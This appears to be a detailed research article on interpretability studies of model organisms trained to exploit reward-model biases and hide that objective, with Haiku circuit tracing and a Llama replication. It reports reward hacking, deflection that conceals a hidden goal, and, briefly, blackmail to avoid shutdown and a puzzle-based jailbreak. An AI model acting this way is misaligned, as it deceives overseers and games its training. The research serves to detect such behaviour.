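In the next example, a user asks for some top law schools. The model lists five, praises their faculty and job placement rates, and then starts a new paragraph advising the user to call 9-1-1 if they witness a crime. This advice reflects the test bias about discussions of law.

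Lindsey and colleagues kept the reply up to the start of that paragraph and had the model continue it 50 times. The model did not always mention 9-1-1. In more than half of the continuations, it encouraged the user to vote, which is a train bias. The table shows the results with and without inhibiting the RM-bias features, with 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small samples.

| Continuation | Normal | 95% interval | RM-bias features inhibited | 95% interval |
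|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions calling 9-1-1 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 29–56% | 3 of 50 (6%) | 2–16% |
| Encourages voting | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% | 0 of 50 (0%) | 0–7% |

The intervals with and without inhibition don't overlap for either behaviour, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 42% and 56%, however, could easily be chance.

These intervals cover only the randomness of sampling from one fixed starting point, not the variation between questions. At that starting point, the model had already finished its answer and begun a new paragraph. Many replies about law schools might end before then, so the model does not necessarily add one of these reminders to 98% of them.

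The researchers traced the first word of the new paragraph. As with the poem, the RM-bias features receive input from features for the assistant and AI. The RM-bias features and features for the topic, law, together activate features that promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way". They also activate features for reporting suspicious activity or medical emergencies to the authorities, and for voting and civic engagement.

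This graph is more informative than the poem's graph because it includes features for what the model adds as well as for the act of adding something. The model represents both possible reminders before it writes the first word of either.

The voting reminder also suggests that the model applies the biases loosely. In the documents, reward models favour such reminders in political discussions, and a list of law schools is not really a political discussion. Because law and politics are related, features for law may activate features for voting without any step that checks whether the discussion is political.

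### Chocolate in a soup

The last example is a train bias. The user asks for a one-word answer naming the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model replies "Chocolate".

The RM-bias features contribute weakly to this answer, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Several paths that don't involve the RM-bias features promote "chocolate" more strongly. These paths run through features, such as those for herbs and aromatics, that are active in recipes unrelated to chocolate but still directly raise the score for "chocolate".

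Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning created a "hardwired" bias towards mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is cooking. The same training also strengthened the more general path through the RM-bias features, which favours the same answer.

Parallel paths like these are common in language models. When the original Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", one path goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another connects Dallas to Austin directly. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several paths on almost every prompt they studied.

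Inhibiting the RM-bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", even though the RM-bias path is weak. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so a weak path can change the answer when the top scores are close. Suppose "chocolate" has a score of 6, with 5 points from cooking features and 1 from RM-bias features, and "vegetables" has a score of 5.5. Removing the RM-bias features would lower "chocolate" to 5 and make "vegetables" the top answer, although those features supplied only a sixth of the original score.

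The experiment also did more than turn the RM-bias features off: it set them to the opposite of their normal value. If "vegetables" had a score of only 4.5, setting the features to zero would leave "chocolate" ahead at 5, but reversing them would lower "chocolate" to 4 and put "vegetables" ahead. The experiment therefore shows that the features can change the answer, but not that the model would have recommended vegetables if they had been inactive.

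### A constant concept and a cue from the conversation

In both the poem and law-school examples, the RM-bias features are active because the model is speaking as the assistant, and they affect the reply when they combine with features for a particular topic. With poetry features, they lead to an added rhyme, and with law features, they lead to a reminder about emergencies or voting.

A similar combination appears when the original Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a dangerous request. Features for requests about weapons combine with features for human–assistant dialogue to activate features for harmful requests and refusals. The biased replies, though unusual, therefore come from an ordinary kind of mechanism.

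If training on the train biases strengthened these shared features, any other bias linked to them could also start to influence replies. That would explain how the model applies biases it only read about. The graphs support this explanation for two of the five test biases.

The chocolate example suggests that rehearsal can also build shortcuts. After many rewarded examples, the model had direct connections from cooking to chocolate. It had almost no rewarded examples of added rhymes to build a similar shortcut from, so we expect the rhymes to depend more on the RM-bias features.

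Voting complicates this contrast because it is a train bias, yet none of the 50 continuations mentioned it when the researchers inhibited the RM-bias features. Rehearsing a behaviour doesn't always make it independent of those features, at least in this conversation. This may be because the model had rehearsed voting reminders mainly in political discussions. It could have a direct connection from politics to voting that a question about law schools doesn't activate.

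The evidence for a difference between behaviours the model read about and behaviours it rehearsed therefore comes mostly from the soup example. A better test would inhibit the RM-bias features across many ordinary questions and measure how often the model exploits each of the 52 biases. If rehearsal builds shortcuts around these features, the train biases should survive inhibition more often than the test biases, especially in the contexts where the model practised them.

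### What the graphs leave out

The three examples were selected from cases where the tracing succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published cases as a biased sample. Their estimate covers their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in general, so the success rate for tracing biased replies could be higher or lower.

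The choice of examples matters because steering single SAE features sometimes had the wrong effect. Steering worked best for the added rhymes and for chocolate in a recipe, and two of the three traced examples involve these behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues did not present graphs for the Chinese compliment or the Portuguese exclamation mark, where the effect had the wrong sign. Inhibition worked as expected in the three traced cases, but the results don't explain why steering failed in others.

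The stand-in model also misses part of the activity of the model it replaces. The largest CLT for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 22%. The CLT for the Haiku model traced here had only 10 million features, and larger CLTs generally reconstruct activations better. It was also trained without conversations, while the original model's CLT was trained on a mixture that included fine-tuning data. Its errors on the three chats may therefore have been larger. Some of the influence that the graphs assign to error terms could come from other mechanisms, including direct habits like the one for chocolate.

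Even where the stand-in reproduces the activations well, it may respond to changes differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured in the original model, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports median rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 in similar tests of graphs for three image generators.

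Ameisen and colleagues also found that when they disturbed both the stand-in and the original, the two responded in broadly similar ways one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. A single link in the poem's graph is therefore more reliable than the whole chain, which runs from the chat format to the RM-bias features, then to features for additions, then to the word "And".

Because attention is frozen, the graph also would not show any effect of the RM-bias features on whether the model attends to the request for a poem when it writes "And".

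In an experiment on the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect of switching off features depended on whether attention was frozen. A user tricked the model into starting a dangerous set of instructions by hiding a key word in a puzzle, and the model broke off at the start of its next sentence with "However". The researchers then switched off features for the start of a new sentence. With attention frozen, the model still refused, but without saying "However". When attention could also change, the model continued with the instructions.

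### What the inhibition tests can establish

The changes in the model's replies are the strongest evidence in all three examples. Changes in other features are much less informative. The experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph, so with attention frozen, inhibiting one feature almost automatically reduces the features it directly promotes. For example, if the model stops mentioning 9-1-1, that supports the graph much more than a weakening of the features for added text does.

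The size of the change is harder to interpret. Researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changes much. Ameisen and colleagues think this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism, so exaggerating the change to them compensates for the missing part. But as with the SAE features, such a large change may put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach.

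The choice of layers can also make the effect look larger. A CLT feature contributes to many layers, so researchers must decide at which layer the intervention ends. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several end points and used the one with the largest effect. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same here, the drop from 48% to 12% is closer to the maximum effect of this group of features than to its typical effect.

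The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with other features. Lindsey and colleagues don't describe a control that inhibited a random group of features with the same strength. That would be a fairly weak test, because many random features would have little to do with conversations. Inhibiting other features that are always active when the model speaks as the assistant would be more convincing. If that also removed the reminders about 9-1-1, the effect might come from disrupting the assistant in general rather than from suppressing information about reward models.

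The paper also describes no test of whether inhibiting the RM-bias features changes unrelated behaviour. In the poem and law-school graphs, these features act through features for adding something to a complete answer, so inhibiting the RM-bias features might suppress all kinds of closing remarks, such as an offer to help further. Researchers could measure whether such remarks become rarer and whether the model's answers stay as accurate.

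The intervention did not simply make the model incoherent, since "Vegetables" is a sensible answer to a question about soup. The intervention also affected three quite different additions, as we would expect if the features concern the biases in general.

A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) avoids several of these problems. Researchers gave the original Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but when they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Pushing a single refusal feature below zero restored accuracy to 93%. Damaging a model would be unlikely to make its answers more accurate, and 129 questions are a much broader test than one. No comparable result on a large set of questions exists for the RM-bias features.

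The inhibition results make it likely that the RM-bias features help cause these three replies. They are much weaker evidence about how much the features normally contribute, or whether the effect is specific to reward-model biases.

### Later work on circuit tracing

Several research groups have since rebuilt the method and applied it to open models. In a joint review, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. For example, the small model Gemma 2 2B also represents Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, alongside more direct paths. The method therefore works on models other than Anthropic's, although the replications described in the review do not include the RM-bias circuits.

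The review also identifies limits that would apply to those circuits. An attribution graph shows only how a model handled one prompt, so the graph for a one-line poem can't establish that the model handles a sonnet the same way. Researchers would have to combine graphs from many prompts to find out. In many cases, error terms still block the path researchers most want to follow.

The gap in explaining attention has become smaller. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. An attention head, one of the components that move information between positions, gives a score to each earlier position. If $x_q$ is the activation at the position that receives information and $x_k$ the activation at the position that may supply it, the score is

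$$x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j$$

As before, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the attention head. Each term in the sum measures how much a pair of features, one at each position, raises or lowers attention between the two positions. The full formula also includes bias and error terms.

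In one test, the original Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The earlier graphs explained very little, showing only that the model answered "B" because it had drawn on the text of option B. The new method showed that attention heads were responding to "correct answer" features on that option. Moving those features to a different option changed the model's answer. Error terms still hid part of how the model had identified the correct option.

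The same analysis could show whether RM-bias features help direct attention to the word "poem", or whether the model would attend to it without them. Kamath and colleagues did not apply it to the Haiku model. Their version also replaces the CLT with SAEs at every layer, so one feature's influence on another through an MLP layer can no longer be calculated by simple multiplication. This version explains more about attention but makes other parts of the graph less dependable.

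Some researchers now avoid the stand-in. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, which leave no reconstruction error because they belong to the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Steering small groups of neurons that link cities to their states also changed the model's answers. The method still freezes attention while it assigns influence.

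These results challenge one of the original reasons for using learned features, the claim that single neurons respond to too many unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output instead of only what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similarly positive conclusion and includes random directions as a baseline, a kind of comparison the three examples lack.

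Neurons could be especially useful for studying the direct path to chocolate. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and finds that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. Applied to the Haiku model, this comparison could show whether training changed neurons already related to cooking so that they also promoted chocolate, and whether there was no such change for the added rhymes, which the model was hardly trained to write.

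*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster features with less human work, which would make it more practical to trace hundreds of biased replies instead of three.

It's unclear whether Anthropic will return to these circuits. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to decompose models completely to research with nearer-term uses in AI safety. Outside researchers can't retrace the three replies, because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They need an open model with the same training.

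## What a replication in Llama 3.3 70B found

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the Haiku experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and published the training data and the weights from each stage of training. Their model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, even though they used a different training method. The evidence about its internal features is weaker than the evidence for the Haiku model, but anyone can check it.

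### A simpler training method

The researchers trained Llama on the same synthetic documents but left out the document tag. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used for the Haiku model. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply preferred to the other. It is easier to run with open software because the training involves no reinforcement learning.

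To make the pairs, the researchers took prompts from UltraChat, a public dataset of conversations, and had the mid-trained model write six replies to each. For four of the replies, they used the same kind of score-maximising system prompt as in the Haiku experiment and started the model's hidden plan with a sentence about exploiting the biases from the Oxford study. The model wrote the other two without either addition. A language model then counted the train biases in each reply, and the researchers paired the two replies that had the most with the two that had the fewest, leaving out the plans.

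If $y^+$ is the higher-scoring reply to a prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the lower-scoring one, DPO minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $p$ is the model in training, and the constant $\beta$ sets how closely $p$ stays to $p_0$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, and it falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other one.

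A second round of DPO trained the model to hide its objective. This round covered the bias against tracing a chatbot's behaviour to flaws in its training, which left 46 train biases and five test biases for the first round.

In all stages, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only 256 columns and $A$ only 256 rows. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, this means training about 4.2 million numbers instead of 67 million. Each stage had its own adapter, so other researchers can remove the concealment training and keep the rest.

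### Test biases after DPO and after fine-tuning

Sheshadri and colleagues measured exploitation on all five test biases and five of the train biases, with 100 prompts for each. Claude wrote prompts that would make a biased reply obviously wrong. For example, a question about what goes into a proper martini tests whether the model adds chocolate. DPO raised exploitation of both train and test biases, and the concealment training left it about the same. These prompts make the biases much easier to apply than ordinary questions do, so the rates are not comparable with the Haiku model's 45%.

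The test biases also rose in Llama, but the researchers don't report training a Llama model without the documents for comparison. In the Haiku experiment, that comparison gave the strongest behavioural evidence that the documents mattered.

Fine-tuning the mid-trained model on only the high-scoring replies from the DPO pairs increased exploitation of the train biases but reduced exploitation of the test biases to below its level after mid-training.

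They suggest that mistakes in filtering out the test biases explain the result. A judge can easily spot an extra rhyme about the task in a poem, but may be less reliable at noticing when a reply had an opportunity for one and left it out. The examples the filter missed would then mostly show the model not applying a test bias when it could have.

Suppose the filter misses a pair of poems about France. Both end without an extra rhyme, but the preferred one gives the country's population in parentheses. Let $a$ be the change in log-probability that training gives to the population, and $e$ the change it gives to ending without the rhyme. Fine-tuning on the preferred poem increases $a + e$, so the model learns both habits. The bracket in the DPO formula is instead

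$$(a + e) - e = a$$

Both poems have the same ending, so the ending cancels in DPO and the model learns only the population. In real replies the cancellation is approximate, because the two endings follow different text.

This explanation is plausible, but it has to account for why the Haiku model's rate of exploiting the test biases rose from 20% to 34% during fine-tuning on similarly filtered data. Perhaps the Llama filter made more mistakes. The missing tag could also have contributed, because an untagged version of the Haiku model already exploited the biases more than usual after mid-training. If the same was true of Llama, its rate was already raised before fine-tuning and had further to fall.

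Filtering mistakes could also have helped DPO. The model wrote most of the candidate replies while trying to exploit every bias it knew, including the test biases. If a pair with an extra rhyme in only the preferred poem got past the filter, DPO would have directly trained the model to add the rhyme. The fine-tuned model learned from the same preferred replies and still exploited the test biases less, so such pairs were probably uncommon, but the few there were might have had more effect under DPO.

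Other researchers could settle much of this by searching the training data for poems, counting how many end with an extra rhyme, and retraining without them. The project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, auditing-agents, offers the fine-tuned adapter and the datasets for fine-tuning and DPO, which have about 63,300 rows each.

### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues examined the Llama model's activations with a public SAE from the company Goodfire. Goodfire had trained it before the replication existed, using the original Llama's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. So this SAE, unlike the Haiku one, could not have learned its features from the synthetic documents.

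The researchers added up each feature's activation at the assistant's marker over the prompts in the DPO data and examined the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, stood out. In the model's replies, it is active where the model

- gives a country's population in parentheses;
- writes a number with an unnecessary decimal place;
- recommends films;
- encourages the user to vote;
- sets out a contrast as a list.

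The same feature is active on the synthetic documents, both where they mention the Oxford study and where they describe the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model has connected the biased behaviours with what it learned about reward models.

In the original Llama, however, the feature is mainly active on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, technology and machine learning. Training may have reused this direction, already associated with machine learning, to represent the biases as well. Or the feature may have hardly changed, and may be active in the trained model simply because several biases add technical-looking content.

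The feature's activity on the documents barely helps distinguish the two explanations, because the documents discuss machine learning and the feature should respond to them even in the original model. The biased replies are more informative, because the second explanation requires them to resemble technical writing. Populations and decimal places do, but film recommendations and encouragement to vote do not, which makes reuse somewhat more likely. However, the film recommendations and encouragement to vote often come at the end of an answer on another subject, so the feature could also be responding to an abrupt change of topic.

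Running the original Llama on the same biased replies would be a good test of whether training created the connection. If feature 30277 is just as active on a film recommendation in the original model, training did not create it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the feature's activity in that model only on ordinary conversations.

They also didn't steer or inhibit the feature, so they have no causal evidence that it influences the replies. When the feature is active on a population figure, it might be responding to a number the model has already written. But it is also highly active at the assistant's marker, before the reply begins, so it could play some part in choosing the behaviour. None of the five behaviours was a test bias in the Haiku experiment, so these examples don't show whether the feature is active on behaviours the model had only read about.

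Later work on the Haiku model may explain why the match is so imprecise. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a new SAE on the Haiku model without the synthetic documents. AI agents that investigated the model with this SAE found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias in general.

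The activations still contained the concept. The same researchers trained one copy of the Haiku model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the assistant's marker, the descriptions mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the user only asked "What is your hidden goal?" This training also used no synthetic documents, although the describing copy already knew about the biases because it started as the Haiku model. So an SAE can lack a feature for something the model represents. The activation then has to show up in the closest features the SAE does have, and feature 30277 may be one of these.

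The choice of layer may also matter. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used activations from two-thirds of the way through the Haiku model, the descriptions still mentioned particular biases but no longer mentioned reward models. Goodfire's SAE uses activations from layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers, which is almost as late. If the two models are organised similarly, an SAE for an earlier layer of Llama might find a clearer RM-bias feature.

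Feature 30277 does not show that the Llama model relies less on the concept than the Haiku model does. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared interpretability methods on models that researchers had trained in different ways to show unusual behaviours. How well the methods worked depended strongly on the training method, the behaviour and the model's architecture, and differed greatly even between models that showed a behaviour equally strongly. The Haiku and Llama experiments studied the same behaviour but used different training methods, architectures and SAEs.

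### Features that distinguish hiding from confessing

In *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, James Hoffend did compare the trained Llama model with the original, but for features related to concealment. Hoffend used 3,573 pairs of replies from the concealment training. In each pair, one reply hides the model's objective and the other admits it. Hoffend used the same Goodfire SAE to look for features that were more active on the replies that hide the objective.

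Testing 65,536 features produces many differences by chance, so Hoffend required each feature to have a p-value below $0.05 / 65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Forty-three features met this threshold, although one of the five listed as examples has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is too high.

Hoffend then ran the original Llama on the same replies. The table gives the average difference in activation between replies that hide the objective and replies that admit it.

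| SAE feature | Final Llama model | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in the original model | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| Deflecting with a stock self-description | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| Deflecting with appreciation | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| Reverses direction during training | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The original Llama has no hidden objective, so any difference in the last column comes from the wording of the replies. Wording explains about half of the difference for the appreciation feature, which responds to openings such as "That's an excellent question". For the last feature, the difference is larger in the original model than in the trained one. A feature that seems to reveal something about the trained model can therefore be detecting a style of writing instead. Whether this is true of feature 30277 is an open question.

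Hoffend later compared the three training stages and found that the two deflection features clearly separated the replies only after the concealment training. This agrees with the finding that the concealment features showed no difference between replies that exploit biases and replies that don't. The model seems to have learned to deflect questions separately from learning to exploit the biases.

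That control used about 57,000 pairs from the DPO data, which would also be suitable for testing feature 30277. It did not test that feature because Hoffend selected features for their connection with concealment.

All these results are correlations. Averaging activations over a whole reply can hide a feature that is strongly active on only a few words. The differences disappeared when the analysis included the rest of the conversation.

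### New preferences in the prompt

The Llama model exploits the test biases, which shows that it uses what it learned from the documents, but it may not follow every preference it attributes to reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether it would, using the same kind of news articles as in the Haiku experiment. Over training, the Llama model came to favour reward models only slightly more, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, whereas the Haiku model showed an increase of 11 percentage points.

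Sheshadri and colleagues write that the Llama model has internalised an objective of RM-sycophancy. The results on the test biases support this, but the in-prompt result is a reason for caution. A model that had learned only to exhibit the biases on the Oxford list would exploit the test biases and ignore the new preferences, much as the Llama model did.

Hoffend ran a more direct version of the test. Each prompt stated that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred a feature such as bullet points or hedging, then asked a question about photosynthesis, climate change or making bread. Hoffend sampled 50 replies for each combination of five preferences, three evaluators and three questions, for a total of 2,250.

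| Who has the preference | Replies that follow it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 600 of 750 | 80.0% |
| Peer reviewers | 600 of 750 | 80.0% |
| General readers | 588 of 750 | 78.4% |

If the replies are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between reward models and general readers is about −2.5 to 5.7 percentage points. A difference as large as the Haiku model's falls outside this interval. Taken at face value, this result means the model gave reward models no special treatment.

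But the test was probably not sensitive enough to establish this. When a prompt states a preference just before a question, a helpful model will usually follow it much like an instruction, whoever the preference belongs to. Compliance was already near 80%, which left little room for reward models to have an extra effect.

The automatic checks make this ceiling effect worse. In Hoffend's code, any reply with more than three line breaks counts as using bullet points, and any reply with the word "might" counts as hedging. A reply counts as mentioning a historical figure if it contains the digits 18, so a bread recipe with an oven temperature of 180°C would pass. Many ordinary answers would pass even if no preference were stated, but the experiment didn't include a condition without a stated preference for comparison. If four of the five checks always passed and the fifth never did, the total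 would be 600 of 750, which is the result in two of the three groups.

The code also gives the model each prompt as plain text, without chat-format markers. In the Haiku model, knowledge of reward models seems to be tied to the chat format. If the same is true of the Llama model, Hoffend's prompts may have lacked what normally activates that knowledge.

Hoffend suggests giving the evaluators conflicting preferences, which would avoid the ceiling effect because a reply could satisfy only one of them. Højmark and colleagues designed their experiments with OpenAI models around such conflicts. Testing the Llama model the same way, with reward models and users given conflicting preferences, would show much more clearly whose preferences it follows.

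### The model's own account of its behaviour

Before the concealment training, the Llama model sometimes explained its habits in terms of the documents. In one conversation, it described the efficiency of photosynthesis as 3.5% "or roughly 1:28 odds" and ended with recommendations for documentaries. When the user asked about this, the model attributed these choices to biases in reward models and cited a University of Oxford study from December 2024. After the concealment training, it answered the same question by saying it finds the odds format helpful.

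The first answer matches the researchers' account of the model, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism. A model trained on thousands of documents that attribute such habits to reward models can repeat that explanation whether or not it is true of its own behaviour.

The final Llama model concealed the biases more completely than the Haiku model did. Marks and colleagues got information about the biases from the Haiku model in 1.2% of samples by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Both methods almost always failed on the final Llama model. Given a text about an assistant that inappropriately adds chocolate to recipes, it attributed the behaviour to a wish to satisfy users.

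Further training can recover some of the hidden information. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the subject. They then trained a single low-rank adapter that makes each version describe its own habit. They added this adapter to the final model from the replication, which they had not used in training the adapter.

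Over 100 general questions about unusual behaviour, the model admitted to 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. Fifteen of the 16 were biases it had been trained on directly, and one was a test bias. Five test biases are too few to show whether the model is better at describing biases it was directly trained on than biases it only saw described in documents.

Some of the 16 may also be lucky guesses. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often makes models falsely claim habits from its own training data. To get a baseline, one could attach the adapter to the original Llama, ask the same questions, and count how many of the 52 biases appear in its answers.

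The model did not state in any of its answers that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. This would make sense if it had learned many separate habits with no common aim. But the model might have such an aim without reporting it, because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report only one habit per model, and the concealment training had targeted talk about reward models.

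## Explanations of how absorbed descriptions come to guide behaviour

While researchers trained the Haiku model to put chocolate in recipes and populations after the names of countries, it also began to add rhymes to poems, which it had only read about. There are at least four possible explanations:

- A shared concept: the model represents what reward models favour, training connects that concept to the assistant, and the topic of the conversation determines which favoured behaviour appears.
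- Self-description: the documents describe chatbots that exploit the biases, and the model comes to treat this as a description of itself.
- A constant push: training shifts the model's activations in nearly the same direction in every reply, and the shift promotes the test biases along with the train biases.
- Separate habits: the model learns each behaviour on its own, and the documents only make the behaviours easier to learn.

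These explanations overlap, since a constant push could be how training connects a shared concept to the assistant. But they lead to different predictions about the five test biases, and researchers could check several of those predictions on the public Llama weights.

### A shared concept

The circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced fit this explanation well, because the same RM-bias features contributed to different biases depending on the topic. If training strengthened the influence of these features, every test bias linked to them should become more common.

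Language models readily extend a pattern from some items to the rest. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models facts about fictitious people. In one version, the training data gave everyone's country but a programming language for only 20% of the people. People from the same country always used the same language. Four of the five models applied this arbitrary pairing to the other 80%. Llama 3 8B, for instance, gave the correct language an average rank of 0.77, where 0 is the top of the list and guessing among the five languages would average 2. Qwen 2 7B did worse than guessing, at 3.63.

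The Haiku model's training had a similar structure. The documents supplied one fact about all 52 behaviours, that reward models favour them, and later training supplied a second fact about 47 of them, that the assistant does them. The model's task was harder, though, because it had to turn each description into a different behaviour instead of choosing from five answers.

Huang and colleagues explain the result by how training selects one solution among many that fit the data. In a simple one-layer model, they show that gradient descent favours weights with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This tends to favour matrices with few independent patterns. A toy matrix shows the effect:

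$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for chocolate and the extra rhyme, and the columns for "reward models favour it" and "the assistant does it". Training fixes three of the entries and leaves $x$ open. The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{(x-1)^2+4}$ for $x \le 1$ and $1+x$ for larger $x$, so it is smallest at $x = 1$, where the assistant also adds the rhyme. If training minimised the sum of the squared entries instead, $x$ would be 0 and the assistant would leave the rhyme out.

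The concept that connects the behaviours need not be the approval of reward models. Membership of the Oxford list would work just as well.

A model also can't extend every pattern it knows. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave arbitrary labels to facts that models had already learned. For example, they labelled European places "crab" and Asian places "zebra". They trained each model on the labels of some places without stating the rule, then asked for the labels of others. Across 70 kinds of fact and 11 models, success depended strongly on whether a simple linear classifier could read the original fact, such as the continent, from the model's activations before this training. Within each model, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, and still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the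 facts and for three other properties.

The Haiku model's good score on questions about the biases is therefore weak evidence that it could generalise from them. If the shared-concept explanation is right, a linear classifier using the model's activations after mid-training should be able to separate the behaviours that reward models supposedly favour from similar invented ones. The test biases it identifies most clearly should then increase most. Mehri and Schütze studied facts from ordinary pretraining, so their result may not carry over to facts from synthetic documents.

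*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) shows that, in a very simple model, fine-tuning can make stored facts usable without revisiting each of them, as long as it covers enough of the relations and phrasings through which the model first learned them. The 52 biases share one relation, what reward models prefer, so training on 47 of them could plausibly make the other five usable.

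### Stored facts that the model does not use

The shared-concept explanation also has to account for the model's behaviour after mid-training, when it knew the biases but rarely exploited them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied a similar gap. They taught models new biomedical and academic facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. Qwen 2.5 7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the two-step questions.

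Dai and colleagues then copied the model's own representation of the main entity in a question from one layer to another, which added no new information. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4%. Across six models and both subjects, accuracy on two-step questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. These gains are upper limits because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. They conclude that the models had stored the facts in layers where the computation for the second step could not use them.

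Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, describe the model components required for such a step. Some store a new fact as a change in their weights, while others, which the model developed in pretraining, retrieve the fact and process it further. A model that learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can then answer a question about the language people speak in his city.

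Later training might therefore have made the facts about biases available where the Haiku model generates its output. But a mid-trained model could already exploit the biases when a system prompt instructed it to aim for a high score, so without that prompt it seems to have lacked a reason to use the facts.

That model also had a scratchpad. Once it had written a fact there, it could read the fact from its own text, so the layer that stored the fact no longer mattered. The finished Haiku model adds a rhyme without writing a plan first. Later training may therefore have given it both a reason to use the facts and a more direct way to use them.

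### A description of itself

In a comment on the Alignment Forum post by Marks and colleagues, Marks points out that the model was trained on a lot of text explicitly describing language models that exploit the biases. It may simply have learned to be that kind of language model.

The documents alone did not make the model exploit the biases, so this explanation needs a second step, in which training on the 47 train biases teaches the model that the description applies to it. The model would then take on the rest of the description, including the test biases. This explanation predicts that exploitation of the test biases would not have increased if the documents had described only reward models' preferences and never mentioned chatbots that exploit them.

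Anthropic has used a similar process to improve Claude's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic thinks Claude should behave and why. They expected that after this training, "fine-tuning on a subset of those characteristics elicits the entire character", and compared this to the effect in the Haiku experiment.

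One test is a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. After training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on positive stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The models then received only general chat training. In a separate experiment, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a Haiku-class model, and the versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

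These results show that descriptions of an assistant's character can change behaviour in situations the descriptions do not cover. They are less useful for determining whether self-description or a shared concept explains the change. The documents about Claude explained its values as well as its behaviour, so the models might have learned what Anthropic approves of and acted on that.

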